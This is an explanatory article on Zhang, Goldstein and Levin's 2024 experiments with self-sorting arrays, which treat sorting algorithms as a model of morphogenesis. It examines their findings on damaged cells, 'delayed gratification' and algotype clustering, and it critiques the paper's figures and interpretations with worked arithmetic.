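# Self-Sorting Arrays: The Zhang, Goldstein and Levin Experiments and the Dispute over Unprogrammed Goals

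## What did the researchers build, and why use sorting algorithms?

A self-sorting array is a list of numbers in which each number has its own rule for when to change places, so the list gets sorted without a central program moving the numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, built such lists using three sorting methods that computer science students learn early. In some runs they disabled some of the numbers, and in others they mixed numbers that followed different methods. They observed two behaviors that no line of the code specifies. The order of a list sometimes got worse before it got better, and numbers following the same method tended to cluster together for a while. Michael Levin interprets this as a very simple form of intelligence, with goals that nobody programmed, while his critics consider it an ordinary consequence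 of simple rules.

The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* that August. The figures quoted here come from the preprint. Levin is a developmental biologist at the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University in Massachusetts and at Harvard's Wyss Institute. Taining Zhang is also affiliated with the Wyss Institute, and Adam Goldstein with the University of Oxford and Astonishing Labs.

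### Why a biologist would sort numbers

The study starts from an effect in frogs that Levin helped to document in 2012. When experimenters scramble a tadpole's facial features, the features move back to their proper positions as the animal matures. A fixed set of movements could not do this, because the features start from the wrong places. Zhang and colleagues model only one aspect of this repair, the order of the organs from head to tail. If each organ has a number for its proper place in that order, repairing the animal amounts to sorting a list.

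Sorting algorithms are useful here because they are too simple to contain an undiscovered mechanism. In a recorded conversation, *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin explained that a surprise in living tissue doesn't settle much, since "somebody can always say there is a mechanism for that" which biologists have yet to find. A sorting algorithm is only a few lines long, and people have studied such algorithms for decades. Astrachan (2003), in *Bubble Sort*, a history of that method, wrote that textbooks "invariably mention" it. The argument is that if even this code does something unexpected, knowing all the parts of a system doesn't guarantee knowing what the system can do. The paper also has more practical aims, such as helping biologists understand how tissue lays down an axis and how a group of cells copes with defective members.

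The likeness to tadpoles goes only so far. Zhang and colleagues describe the repair of a face as closed-loop control, in which cells go on correcting errors until the anatomy is right. They describe their own sorting rules as open-loop, because no step in the code checks whether a move had the desired effect. (A number does compare itself with another before it moves, which is feedback of a modest kind.)

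The paper takes its definition of "intelligence" from the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 and meant some competence at reaching a goal despite obstacles and surprises. James compared two magnets separated by a piece of wood, which press against it and never go around, with Romeo and Juliet, who soon find another way to meet when a wall separates them. The paper defines a "goal" as a target state that a system can reach at least some of the time when things get in its way, whether or not the system knows it has one. This definition is deliberately broad, so it covers a thermostat and any working sorting program, whose goal is the sorted list. Everyone agrees that the programmer supplied that goal, and the dispute is over whether the program also has goals that nobody programmed.

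### Three sorts, and three rules for cells

Take the list 3, 4, 1, 2 and put it in rising order.

Bubble sort goes through the list from the left, compares each number with the next, and swaps the two if the larger comes first. In the list 3, 4, 1, 2, the first pass leaves 3 and 4 alone, then moves the 4 past the 1 and the 2, giving 3, 1, 2, 4. The second pass moves the 3 past the same two numbers, and the list is sorted after four swaps in total. In the cell-view version, each number is a "cell", the paper's word for an element that runs its own copy of the rule, and no single procedure goes through the list. A Bubble cell can read the values of its two neighbours. It moves left if it is smaller than its left neighbour and right if it is larger than its right neighbour. In 3, 4, 1, 2, only the 4 and the 1 can move, and whichever moves first swaps places with the other.

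Insertion sort builds up an ordered stretch at the left end and inserts the remaining numbers into it one at a time. The 3 and the 4 already form such a stretch. The 1 moves left past the 4 and the 3, then the 2 does the same, so the sort again takes four swaps. An Insertion cell can read every cell to its left but can swap only with its immediate left neighbour. It moves when the cells to its left are in order and it is smaller than that neighbour. (One figure caption in the paper has "right" where the methods section has "left", but another caption describes the program as always keeping the left side in order, which suggests that "left" is correct.) At any moment, only the first cell that is smaller than the cell before it can meet both conditions, so the cells make the same swaps in the same order as the textbook program.

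Selection sort finds the smallest number in the whole list and swaps it into first place, then finds the next smallest and swaps it into second place, and so on. Here that takes two swaps, the 1 with the 3 and then the 2 with the 4. In the cell-view version, each cell stores a target position, which starts as the leftmost place in the list. If the cell at that position is larger, the two swap. If it is smaller, the swap fails and the target shifts one place to the right.

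These rules differ much more than their common label suggests. Zhang and colleagues present all three as decisions that a cell makes from its own local perspective, and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who joined the recorded conversation, said purely local interaction is what makes any larger pattern truly emergent. Only the Bubble rule fits that description. An Insertion cell near the right-hand end of a list of 100 needs information about whether some ninety cells are in order before it can move. A Selection cell can swap places with a cell at the far end of the list. Neither rule uses a central controller, but both involve information or movement that spans the whole list. This matters when applying the results to living tissue, because a cell in an embryo does not swap places with one on the far side of the body in a single step.

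### How to measure order

The paper's main measure is sortedness, the share of cells that are larger than the cell before them. The first cell has nothing before it and counts as in order. In 3, 4, 1, 2 the only offender is the 1, so three cells in four pass and sortedness is 75 percent. Monotonicity error counts the offenders instead, so here it is 1. For a list of N different numbers the two carry the same information:

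sortedness = 1 − (monotonicity error / N)

Both measures compare only adjacent cells. A third, standard in computer science, counts inversions across the whole list. An inversion is any pair of cells in the wrong order, adjacent or not. The list 3, 4, 1, 2 has four inversions: 3 and 1, 3 and 2, 4 and 1, and 4 and 2.

The difference appears as soon as the cells start to move. Insertion cells make the run below, which is one of several possible for Bubble cells.

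| List | Inversions | Monotonicity error | Sortedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The number of inversions falls by one at every step, but sortedness drops by a third on the first swap and later stays the same while the list keeps improving. Only a list in perfect order scores 100 percent, so sortedness can show whether a list is finished, but it is a poor measure of how much work remains.

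### Did the lists sort, and at what cost?

Zhang and colleagues ran each cell-view algorithm 100 times on random lists of 100 different numbers, with no damaged cells, and every version sorted every list completely. Bubble cells needed 2,448.8 swaps on average, Insertion cells 2,482.8 and Selection cells 1,095.5. The Bubble and Insertion counts did not differ significantly from those of the traditional programs (p = 0.47 and 0.24), but Selection cells made about eleven times as many swaps as traditional Selection sort.

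The match for Bubble and Insertion had to occur, though Zhang, Goldstein and Levin present it as an experimental finding. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. When two neighbouring cells in the wrong order swap, only that pair's order changes, because every other cell is still to the left of both or to the right of both. Each such swap therefore removes exactly one inversion. A sorted list has no inversions, so the number of swaps needed to sort a list equals the number of inversions it had at the start, regardless of who decides on the swaps or in what order they happen.

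The average follows directly. A list of 100 numbers contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and in a random list each pair has an even chance of standing in the wrong order. That gives

100 × 99 / 4 = 2,475 swaps.

This number varies from one random list to another with a standard deviation of about 168, so an average over 100 lists will typically fall within about 17 of 2,475. The Insertion result is 8 away. The Bubble result is 26 away, a slightly larger gap than usual but still due to chance. Lists that mixed Bubble and Insertion cells averaged 2,476. The significance tests therefore compared one batch of random lists with another. If both versions had started from the same lists, their swap counts would have been identical.

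The same reasoning shows that Bubble cells always finish sorting. An unsorted list must contain at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, so some cell can always move. Each move removes one inversion, and the list has a finite number of them.

Selection is an exception to the formula because its cells can swap with distant cells. In 4, 2, 3, 1, exchanging the two end cells removes all five inversions in one swap. Selection cells therefore need fewer than half the swaps of the other two kinds. The paper calls Selection "more efficient" and later uses this to explain why cells of one kind gather together, but the description calls for some care, because a move across ninety places counts as one swap, the same as a move to the place next door. The traditional program needs even fewer swaps, about 95 for a random list of 100, because it finds the right number before it moves anything.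 Selection cells need more because they all try for the first place at once, and a cell that gets there early loses it when a smaller one arrives.

The result seems to change when comparisons are included. Zhang and colleagues also counted every comparison as a step, because a living cell uses energy to sense as well as to move. By that count, cell-view Bubble took 1.5 times fewer steps than the traditional version, and Insertion 2.03 times fewer. Selection took 1.17 times as many, a much smaller gap than in swaps alone, since traditional Selection sort makes 4,950 comparisons for its 95 or so swaps. They conclude that the cell-view versions of two of the three algorithms are more efficient, probably because a cell stops comparing itself with others once it has reached its target position.

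That explanation is hard to square with the rules. A Bubble cell can read only its two neighbours, so it cannot detect that it has reached its final position and must keep checking in case a neighbour changes. The Insertion figure is odder. A textbook Insertion sort of 100 random numbers makes about 2,570 comparisons and 2,475 swaps, roughly 5,045 steps. An Insertion cell has to compare itself with its left neighbour before every swap, so 2,475 swaps require at least 4,950 steps. If every comparison counts, the cells could save at most 2 percent. The reported factor of 2.03 is almost exactly 5,045 divided by the 2,483 swaps alone, as if the cells' comparisons had not been counted. That could be a coincidence, but the Bubble factor of 1.5 also comes out right if the program counted one comparison per swap and ignored the rest. Until someone explains the counting, the claim that distributed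 sorting saves effort deserves little weight.

### Who moves first?

Computer scientists had spread the work of sorting across many processors long before 2024. In *A Taxonomy of Parallel Sorting*, Bitton, DeWitt and colleagues traced the subject from the earliest sorting networks onwards. The algorithm most similar to the cell-view Bubble rule is odd-even transposition sort, which dates from the early 1970s and gives each number its own processor. In the first round, the processors compare the numbers in places 1 and 2 and swap them if they are out of order, as they do with those in places 3 and 4, and so on. In the next round, the pairs are 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The two kinds of round alternate, and a list of n numbers is in order after at most n rounds. The total number of swaps still equals the number of inversions, but many swaps happen at once.

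Later work dropped the strict rounds and came closer to what Levin's group would build. OrHai and Teuscher (2011), in *Spatial Sorting Algorithms for Parallel Computing in Networks*, adapted bubble sort and insertion sort to networks of devices that can communicate only over short distances. With enough devices working in parallel, the sorting time grew at most in proportion to the list's length, while the ordinary versions take time proportional to its square. Orhai and Black (2012), in *Parallel Sorting on a Spatial Computer*, simulated a sort with minimal communication in one and two dimensions. The self-sorting list therefore existed before Zhang and colleagues, who added the idea of treating it as an experimental animal by damaging some of its cells and making hybrids.

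Odd-even transposition sort follows a fixed schedule, but the paper gives no schedule for its cells. This matters because the paper describes its algorithms as deterministic, with no randomness. Each cell runs as a separate thread, a part of a program that runs alongside others, while a main thread starts them all and watches for the end. In an ordinary multithreaded program, the operating system decides which thread runs next, and the order can differ from one run to another. *Discussion of a Parallel Bubble Sort*, a page from a university computing course, describes such a program, in which a thread "from time to time" locks two neighbouring places, swaps the numbers if they are out of order, and unlocks the places, but it doesn't specify which thread goes next.

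A rule can be deterministic, in the sense that what a cell sees fixes what it does, even when the history of the whole list is not. With Insertion cells, the order of moves can't vary, because only one cell can move at a time. Bubble cells always finish with the same list after the same number of swaps, though the lists in between may vary. With Selection cells, even the number of swaps depends on which cell moves first. In the list 3, 4, 1, 2, if the 1 moves first, two swaps can finish the job. If the 2 moves first, it swaps with the 3 in the leftmost place, the 1 then swaps with the 2, and the list needs four swaps in all.

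The paper's Python code is public, and if it fixes the order in which elements take turns, the whole process is deterministic in the strong sense. The methods section mentions no such order. This matters because Zhang and colleagues call it "especially significant" that their lists can become less sorted and then recover without any randomness. If the operating system chose which element moved next, the process may have included some randomness.

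## Do the arrays work around damaged cells?

Ordinary sorting programs assume that when the code calls for a swap, the swap happens. Zhang and colleagues dropped that assumption by freezing one, two or three cells in each list. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can still swap with it. An immovable one takes no part in any swap. The healthy cells kept their usual rules, with no step added for noticing damage. When a run ended, the researchers counted the monotonicity error, the number of cells smaller than the cell before them. These are the averages over 100 runs:

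| Frozen cells | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 1.96 | 0.8 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 2.91 | 2.64 | 13.24 |

Selection handles damaged cells best when they can't be moved, and Bubble does best when other cells can move them. With both kinds of damage, every cell-view version ended with fewer errors than its traditional counterpart, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cell-view algorithms tolerate errors better. Much of the table can be derived from the rules with simple arithmetic, but the paper doesn't attempt this.

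### Cells that cannot move

If the 3 in the list 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 cannot move, Bubble cells cannot sort the list. The 3 is already in its proper place, but every other number is on the wrong side of it, and Bubble cells cannot get past it because they swap only with their neighbours. The 4 and 5 are already in order, as are the 1 and 2, so nothing moves. The list ends with two errors, because the 3 is smaller than the 5 before it and the 1 is smaller than the 3. Selection cells can sort the same list in two swaps, because the 1 can move directly to first place and the 2 to second.

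A longer list of Bubble cells ends the same way, as separately sorted blocks with a frozen cell between them. Suppose the frozen cell stands at place p. The cell just before it will be the largest of the left-hand block, so the frozen cell counts as an error unless it is the largest of the first p cells, which has a chance of 1/p. The same argument, counted from the other end, applies to the first cell of the right-hand block. Averaging over all 100 places gives

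expected error = 2 × (1 − H/100), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.19,

or about 1.90. The same method gives 3.67 for two immovable cells and 5.35 for three. The reported averages were 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37, so the block picture accounts for practically all of the error.

For Selection, the healthy cells end up in order among themselves, with the frozen cell stuck somewhere in the sequence. If its number is too large for that place, the next cell counts as an error. If it is too small, the frozen cell itself does. Either way there is one error, unless the frozen cell happened to start in its proper place, which it does once in a hundred lists. The expected error is therefore 0.99, and the paper reports 1.0. (This assumes that a cell whose target place holds an immovable cell tries the next place along. The stated rule doesn't cover that case, but one of the paper's examples shows it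 happening.)

None of this depends on the cells making the decisions. A textbook Bubble sort that kept passing through the list until no swap was possible would produce the same blocks and the same 1.90 errors. If the traditional program did worse, the likely reason is how it reacted to a failed swap. In one of the paper's two descriptions, the controller picks the first number from the left that is larger than its right neighbour and pushes it rightwards. Such a controller could keep returning to the same stuck pair and never reach the rest of the list.

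### Cells that others can move

The cell-view Bubble rule has an advantage when damaged cells can still be moved, because either of two neighbours in the wrong order can start the swap. One frozen cell therefore does no harm, since its neighbours move it into place, and the reported error of 0 follows from the rule. If only one cell in each pair could start the swap, the array would lose this backup.

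The other two Bubble figures don't fit the rules the paper describes. Two frozen cells can never swap with each other, so if the larger starts on the left, it stays on the left. Every other pair of neighbours in the wrong order can still swap. A run with two frozen cells should therefore end with one error if they began in the wrong order and with none otherwise. The average should be 0.5, but the paper reports 0.8, too large a gap for chance over 100 runs. With three frozen cells, the average should be 1 and no run can end with more than two errors, but the reported average is 2.64. Either the program did something the paper doesn't describe, or some runs stopped before the cells had finished.

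The Insertion rule has a similar gap. An Insertion cell moves only when everything to its left is in order. A frozen cell smaller than its left neighbour would permanently prevent every cell to its right from moving. On average, a single frozen cell would leave more than twenty errors. But the paper ranks Insertion ahead of Selection for movable damage, and Selection averaged only 2.24 errors. Presumably the program skips frozen cells when it checks the order.

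Selection does poorly here because its cells can move a frozen cell a long way, and the frozen cell does not move back on its own. For example, if the 2 is frozen in the list 2, 3, 1, the 1 swaps with it to take first place, and the list stays at 1, 3, 2 with the 2 at the far end. This explains why errors occur, but not why a third frozen cell raises the average from 4.36 to 13.24.

### An earlier test with faulty comparisons

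The idea that a slow, simple sort might be robust was about a decade old by then. Ackley (2013) argued in *Beyond efficiency*, an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, that computer scientists prize efficiency too much, because robustness needs redundancy and efficiency removes it. David Ackley is a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, and Levin's group thanks him for comments on its paper. He tested his argument by sorting a shuffled deck of 52 cards with bubble sort and with two much faster methods in wide use, quick sort and merge sort, while one comparison in ten returned a random answer. He then added up how far each card lay from its proper place, a total that peaks at 1,352 for a deck in reverse order.

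Across 1,000 decks, bubble sort made the smallest errors. It compares the same cards repeatedly, so later comparisons often correct earlier mistakes. It also moves a card only one place at a time, so an uncorrected mistake does little damage. Quick sort and merge sort became competitive when Ackley repeated each of their comparisons six times and took the most common result. He then made the faults come in runs by having the comparison repeat its previous result half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while quick sort's passed 550 and merge sort's passed 650. Even with six repeats, the errors of quick sort and merge sort passed 250. A later Haskell software package, *tensort*, available on Hackage, includes a group of sorting methods named Robustsort, designed for the faults in Ackley's essay.

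Ackley's bubble sort had an ordinary central program, so its robustness did not come from cells acting for themselves. His results also help explain the split in the frozen-cell table. Short moves protect a list against wrong comparisons, but they also prevent Bubble cells from passing an immovable cell. A method's robustness can depend on the kind of fault, so "error tolerance" means little unless the type of error is specified.

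### Does a list go backwards to get ahead?

The paper's more ambitious claim is that damaged lists show what Zhang and colleagues call "delayed gratification", a fall in sortedness followed by a larger rise. Similarly, in William James's example, Romeo and Juliet, unlike magnets, can go around what separates them, even if they must first move away from the goal. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system that only ever reduces its error cannot do this.

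Levin described the effect to the neuropsychologist Mark Solms on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast (*Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*). He said that when the algorithms meet a broken cell, "they back off", move other numbers around and eventually get past it. When Solms asked whether the procedure aims at the sorted list or merely follows its steps, Levin said it follows the steps.

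The methods section scores each setback as

D = (gain − loss) / loss

Here the loss is the fall in sortedness from the last peak, and the gain is the rise that follows it. A fall of 2 points and then a rise of 3 would score 0.5. (A figure caption gives the score as gain divided by loss, which would always be higher by exactly 1. The reported averages, some as low as 0.24, fit the first version better, because sortedness rises overall in a successful run.)

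The paper illustrates the idea with a short list in which the 3 cannot take third place because an immovable cell is there. It swaps into fourth place instead. Sortedness drops, and it recovers when the 5 and the 6 swap. One list that fits this description is 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 3, with the 4 frozen:

| List | Sortedness | Inversions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 3 | 83% | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5 | 67% | 2 |
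| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 | 83% | 1 |

In this list, the frozen cell causes the dip. If the 4 were healthy, the 3 would go directly to third place and sortedness would never fall. Only Selection cells have target places, so the example must show a Selection cell or something close to one.

All the algorithms, including the traditional programs, showed some delayed gratification. Zhang and colleagues saw that this proves little by itself, because a random walker also moves away from its goal some of the time, so they checked whether the score depended on the number of frozen cells. For cell-view Bubble it rose from 0.24 with no damage to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three frozen cells. For cell-view Insertion it rose from 1.10 to 1.13, 1.15 and 1.19. Selection had the highest scores of the three but no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues take the rise in Bubble and Insertion as evidence that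 these lists backtrack in response to obstacles and "are not randomly back-tracking through their space".

### A setback in the measure

The baseline of 0.24 with nothing frozen matters as much as the rise. The run from 3, 4, 1, 2 to 1, 2, 3, 4 shows a setback followed by a larger gain, with no obstacle in the list. Sortedness dropped on the first swap, even though inversions fell at every step.

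Sortedness drops because swapping the 4 and the 1 puts that pair in order but creates two new pairs that are out of order, 3 before 1 and 4 before 2. In general, a swap of two neighbours lowers sortedness exactly when the numbers on either side of the pair both lie between the two that swap. In a freshly shuffled list, that holds for about one in six of the possible swaps away from the ends. A third leave sortedness unchanged and half raise it. Dips are therefore routine, and they happen because sortedness compares only neighbours.

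The number of inversions never rises in any of these runs. Under all three rules, a swap moves a smaller number left and a larger one right, which removes at least one inversion. Frozen cells can only prevent swaps, so they don't change this. In the recorded conversation with colleagues, Karl Friston said that the first thing to look for was the energy function that the sorting minimises, and the inversion count fits that role. Programmers already rely on this steady progress. *When would you ever want bubblesort?* recommends bubble sort for graphics programs that have time for only a little sorting in each frame, because even an unfinished sort improves the order.

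A defender of the paper could fairly reply that Romeo's detour also looks like steady progress if one measures the distance he has left to walk instead of his straight-line distance to Juliet. Almost any successful detour has some measure by which it never goes backwards, so finding one for sorting doesn't rule out a detour. Romeo's path is a detour because he would have gone straight without the wall. The useful test is whether the obstacle changes the route in a way that gets the traveller past it.

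Bubble cells fail that test when the obstacle is immovable. They line up in order on each side of the frozen cell and stay there, much like James's magnets against the wood. When a single frozen cell is movable, its neighbours push it into place, so no cell needs to go around it. Selection cells get past an immovable cell, as in the example with the 3, but Selection is the method whose score showed no clear trend with damage.

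### Why would the score rise with damage?

The rise itself still needs an explanation. It can't come from the cells acting independently, because Zhang and colleagues found the same upward trend in the traditional Bubble and Insertion programs. The cell-view Bubble scores averaged 0.16 higher than the traditional ones, but the two Insertion versions differed by only 0.03, which was not significant (p = 0.55).

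A response to obstacles could also be due to chance. A ball rolling down a board of pins is knocked sideways more often when there are more pins, even though the ball has no strategy.

The paper describes its result as "more backtracking", but D compares the size of a recovery with the size of the fall before it. D can therefore go up because recoveries are larger, even if there are no more falls. A run contains many setbacks, and the paper doesn't explain how it combines them into one number. Extra setbacks can raise that number if the paper adds up their scores, but not necessarily if it averages them. The score also depends on how ties in sortedness are treated. In the run from 3, 4, 1, 2, sortedness pauses at 75 percent on the way up, and the setback scores 1 if the rise is counted as continuing through the pause, but 0 if the pause ends it.

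Suppose instead that the score for a run is its net gain in order divided by the sum of its losses. Damage could then raise the score even though the list backtracked less. A random list of 100 starts with 49.5 errors on average, and a run with one immovable cell still removes all but about 1.9 of them. But Bubble cells on opposite sides of the immovable cell can no longer swap, so the average number of swaps falls from 2,475 to about 1,617. It falls to about 1,188 with two immovable cells and 931 with three. With fewer swaps there are fewer chances for a dip, so nearly the same net gain is divided by a smaller loss and the score rises. On the simplest assumption, that dips stay equally common per swap, one immovable cell would raise the Bubble score from 0.24 to about 0.35, but the paper reports 0.29.

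The account also fails for a single movable frozen cell, because Bubble cells then sort the list completely in as many swaps as an undamaged list needs. Any change in the score would have to come from the order of the swaps, which can differ because a frozen cell moves only when a neighbour starts the swap. The paper doesn't specify which kind of frozen cell it used when it measured delayed gratification.

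## Why do cells running the same algorithm gather together?

When each cell runs its own sorting rule, one list can mix cells that follow different rules, which isn't possible when a central program sorts the list. The idea of mixing them comes from developmental biology, where researchers combine cells from two sources, such as axolotl and frog, in one body called a chimera. Zhang and colleagues call a cell's sorting rule its "algotype" and a mixed list a chimeric array. They assigned algotypes at random, kept them fixed for the whole run, and ran each mixture 100 times. No cell could read its own algotype or any other cell's.

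Every mixture sorted its list completely. The paper concludes that the efficiencies of two algotypes "combine linearly", meaning that a mixture needs about the average of the swaps its two kinds would need alone. That holds for Bubble and Selection, which took 1,741 swaps together against an average of 1,772. Insertion and Selection took 1,535, which is 14 percent below their average of 1,789. This is likely because Selection cells, with their long swaps, do much of the sorting while the Insertion cells wait for everything to their left to be in order. So the number of swaps depends partly on when each kind of cell is active, and so does clustering.

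### A rise and a fall

The aggregation value is the share of cells whose left-hand neighbour has the same algotype. With two algotypes in equal numbers, it starts at about 0.5, because a random neighbour is as likely to match as not. It must also end at about 0.5, because the finished list is in numerical order and the algotypes have no connection with the numbers. During sorting, the value rose in every mixture.

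| Mixture | Peak | Share of the run completed | Control peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and Selection | 0.72 | 42% | 0.65 |
| Bubble and Insertion | 0.65 | 21% | 0.61 |
| Selection and Insertion | 0.69 | 19% | 0.57 |
| All three | 0.62 | 22% | not given |

In the control, the researchers gave cells two different labels but the same algorithm, so that any clustering would be due to chance or a fault in the code.

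The paper gives a starting value of 0.5 "in all cases", but a figure caption states that the algotypes were equally common. If so, a random neighbour in the mixture of all three would match only one time in three. Unequal shares could produce 0.5, but the simpler explanation is that "all cases" refers only to the pairs. In that case, the three-way mixture has the lowest peak in the table but the largest rise, from 0.33 to 0.62.

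### Why the controls peak above 0.5

Nothing in a control should cause clustering, but chance alone can produce high peaks in the aggregation value. For a random arrangement of 100 cells, the value has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and a list passes through many arrangements before it is sorted. The highest of ten independent readings would average about 0.58, and the highest of fifty about 0.61. A run provides far fewer independent readings than it has swaps, because a swap between neighbours changes the value by at most 0.02. Chance can therefore account for the control peaks of 0.57 and 0.61, but the peak of 0.65 is harder to explain, because reaching it by chance would take several hundred independent readings.

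These control figures must come from finding the highest point of each run and then averaging those points. Averaging the 100 curves first and then finding the highest point would give almost exactly 0.5 in a control, because the runs peak at different moments and their ups and downs cancel out. The figure caption does describe the control curve as staying near 50 percent.

It's less clear whether the peaks reported for the real mixtures are peaks of an average curve or averages of the peaks from individual runs. Each comes with a single time, such as 42 percent of the way through, which suggests the peak of an average curve. In that case they should be compared with 0.5, and the controls in the table make the effect look too small. If they are averages of peaks, they should be compared with the controls. For Bubble and Insertion, the effect is 0.15 on the first reading and only 0.04 on the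 second. The figure caption also puts the peak for the mixtures at 60 percent, lower than any value in the text. Over 100 runs even 0.04 is well beyond chance, so the clustering is real, but its size is uncertain.

### Different rules, different places

Zhang and colleagues first guessed that cells with a more efficient algotype reach their places early and collect there, until the slower cells catch up and split the groups. The list below shows how this could work with four cells, where B marks a Bubble cell and S a Selection cell.

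| List | Neighbouring pairs that match |
|---|---|
| 4B, 3S, 2B, 1S | 0 of 3 |
| 1S, 3S, 2B, 4B | 2 of 3 |
| 1S, 2B, 3S, 4B | 0 of 3 |

The Selection cell holding 1 jumps straight to first place and sends the 4 to the far end, which leaves both Selection cells on the left and both Bubble cells on the right. The 2 then moves left past the 3, which completes the sort and breaks up the groups. Because the example starts and ends with no matches, any change in the count along the way had to begin with a rise. Clustering in a long random list needs a more general explanation.

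That cause is simple. Suppose that in some part of the list a share p of the cells are Selection cells, otherwise randomly arranged. The chance that two neighbours there match is

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)².

In a randomly mixed stretch of cells, the chance that two neighbours share an algotype is 0.5 when the two algotypes are equally common and higher when they aren't. If Selection cells make up 80 percent of the left half of a list and 20 percent of the right half, the aggregation value is about 0.68. So two algorithms that tend to move their cells to different parts of the list will produce clustering, even if no cell responds to its neighbours' algotypes. Similarly, walkers and cyclists who leave a town together on the same road soon form separate groups, even if none of them try to.

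The Selection rule tends to carry cells to the left. In a shuffled list, a Selection cell holding 90 will usually find a larger number to swap with in the first ten places or so, far to the left of where it belongs. The paper's phrase about cells moving to "the desired positions first" needs correcting, because many Selection cells get ahead by overshooting, like the 3 in the example, which stood one place too far left until the 2 passed it.

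The formula suggests that the clustering can be at least partly predicted, although the paper says it can't be, because none of the algorithms use information about algotypes. Anyone who noticed that Selection cells jump left while Bubble cells move one place at a time could have predicted that like cells would cluster for a while. Predicting a peak of 0.72 at 42 percent of the way through would still require a simulation.

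### Bubble and Insertion

Efficiency does not easily explain why a mixture of Bubble and Insertion cells clusters, though less than the other mixtures, because the two algorithms need practically the same number of swaps. They differ in where their cells are active. Bubble cells can start moving anywhere in the list immediately, but an Insertion cell near the right-hand end has to wait until almost the whole list is in order. While it waits, it behaves like a movable frozen cell.

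The movement of Bubble cells is enough to push waiting Insertion cells together. For example, a long, disordered list might have the numbers 3, 2, 1 near its right-hand end, where the 3 and the 1 are Insertion cells and the 2 is a Bubble cell. The 2 is smaller than the number on its left and larger than the one on its right, so it can move either way, and either move leaves the two Insertion cells side by side. They are in the wrong order, but neither can start a swap until the numbers to its left are sorted. A Bubble cell between two waiting Insertion cells that are in the wrong order will always be out of order with at least one of them, so it moves out and leaves them next to each other. The groups break up once the ordered stretch arrives from the left and the Insertion cells start to swap.

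This account needs only a difference in timing, and it fits a peak early in the run. The paper doesn't test it, but a simulation that recorded where each kind of cell was active could do so quite easily.

### Are predictable neighbours the cause?

When Friston and colleagues discussed the clustering, Levin suggested a more ambitious explanation. A neighbour with the same algotype might be more predictable, so cells that gather with their own kind would in effect be reducing surprise. Mark Solms independently proposed much the same idea on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, and Levin called it "a perfectly reasonable explanation". Levin said his group was testing how many interactions cells have before they cluster, to see whether they need to spend time together first.

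The stated rules don't let cells learn this way. A Bubble cell keeps no record of past encounters, and a Selection cell stores only its target position. One could still describe the clustering as if it reduced surprise, as Friston does with many physical systems, but that wouldn't add a cause beyond the cells' moves. Friston also suggested, more simply, that the algorithms might reduce the same energy function under different constraints on their moves. This fits the three sorting rules well if that function is the inversion count.

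Adam Goldstein pointed out that as cells of the same algotype form longer runs, the algotypes in the whole list can be described more briefly, because one can write "five Bubble cells" instead of listing each one. He wondered whether self-organising systems tend to develop in ways that make their descriptions shorter. In an array with no repeated numbers, however, the description is no shorter at the end than at the start, because the algotypes are just as mixed.

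### Repeated numbers

To separate clustering from the constraints of sorting, Zhang and colleagues used lists of 100 cells with only ten different values, each appearing ten times. Cells with the same value can stand in any order among themselves, so sorting no longer requires mixing the algotypes. The maximum aggregation was 0.69 for Bubble and Selection, 0.63 for Bubble and Insertion, and 0.71 for Selection and Insertion. It came at the end of the process in the two mixtures with Selection cells and 13 percent of the way through in the Bubble and Insertion mixture.

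The researchers took this as support for the efficiency explanation, because lasting clusters appeared only in mixtures of two kinds that differ in efficiency. But the rules alone determine the result for Bubble and Insertion. Both swap only neighbours, and only when one number is strictly larger than the other, so two equal numbers can never pass each other. The ten 5s must therefore finish in their starting order, with their algotypes still random, and the aggregation value must return to about 0.5, even if one kind is much faster than the other.

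A stable sort keeps equal items in their original order. According to labuladong's programming tutorial *Bubble Sort with Stability*, bubble sort is stable, but selection sort isn't, because its long swaps can carry one item past an equal one. For example, the list 2, 1, 1 might have a Selection cell in last place and Bubble cells in the other two. If the Selection cell moves first, it swaps with the 2 and lands ahead of the other 1. If the Bubble cell holding the other 1 moves first, it takes first place and the Selection cell ends up behind it. Either way, the two 1s then stay in the order they arrived. If Selection cells usually arrive first, they will stand together at the front of each group of equal numbers, with the slower cells behind them. Complete separation in all ten groups would give an aggregation value of about 0.80, so the reported values suggest that the separation is partial.

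Levin told Friston and Solms that clustering goes higher when numbers can repeat. He took this as a measure of how strong the tendency to cluster is when the pressure to sort no longer opposes it. The peak values in the paper's text give little support for this. When repeats were allowed, the peak fell from 0.72 to 0.69 for Bubble and Selection and from 0.65 to 0.63 for Bubble and Insertion. It rose only for Selection and Insertion, from 0.69 to 0.71. If sorting had been holding back a tendency to cluster, all three should have risen.

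The paper's figures conflict here, though. Its text also gives average final values of 0.65 and 0.70 for the two Selection mixtures and describes them as higher than any value those mixtures reached with unique numbers. That claim is false given the 0.72 in the text but true given the 60 percent in the figure caption. If the caption is right about the average curves, clustering did increase and Levin's description of the numbers is correct. Even then, the increase would not require a drive, because equal numbers remove some of the swaps that would otherwise break up the groups.

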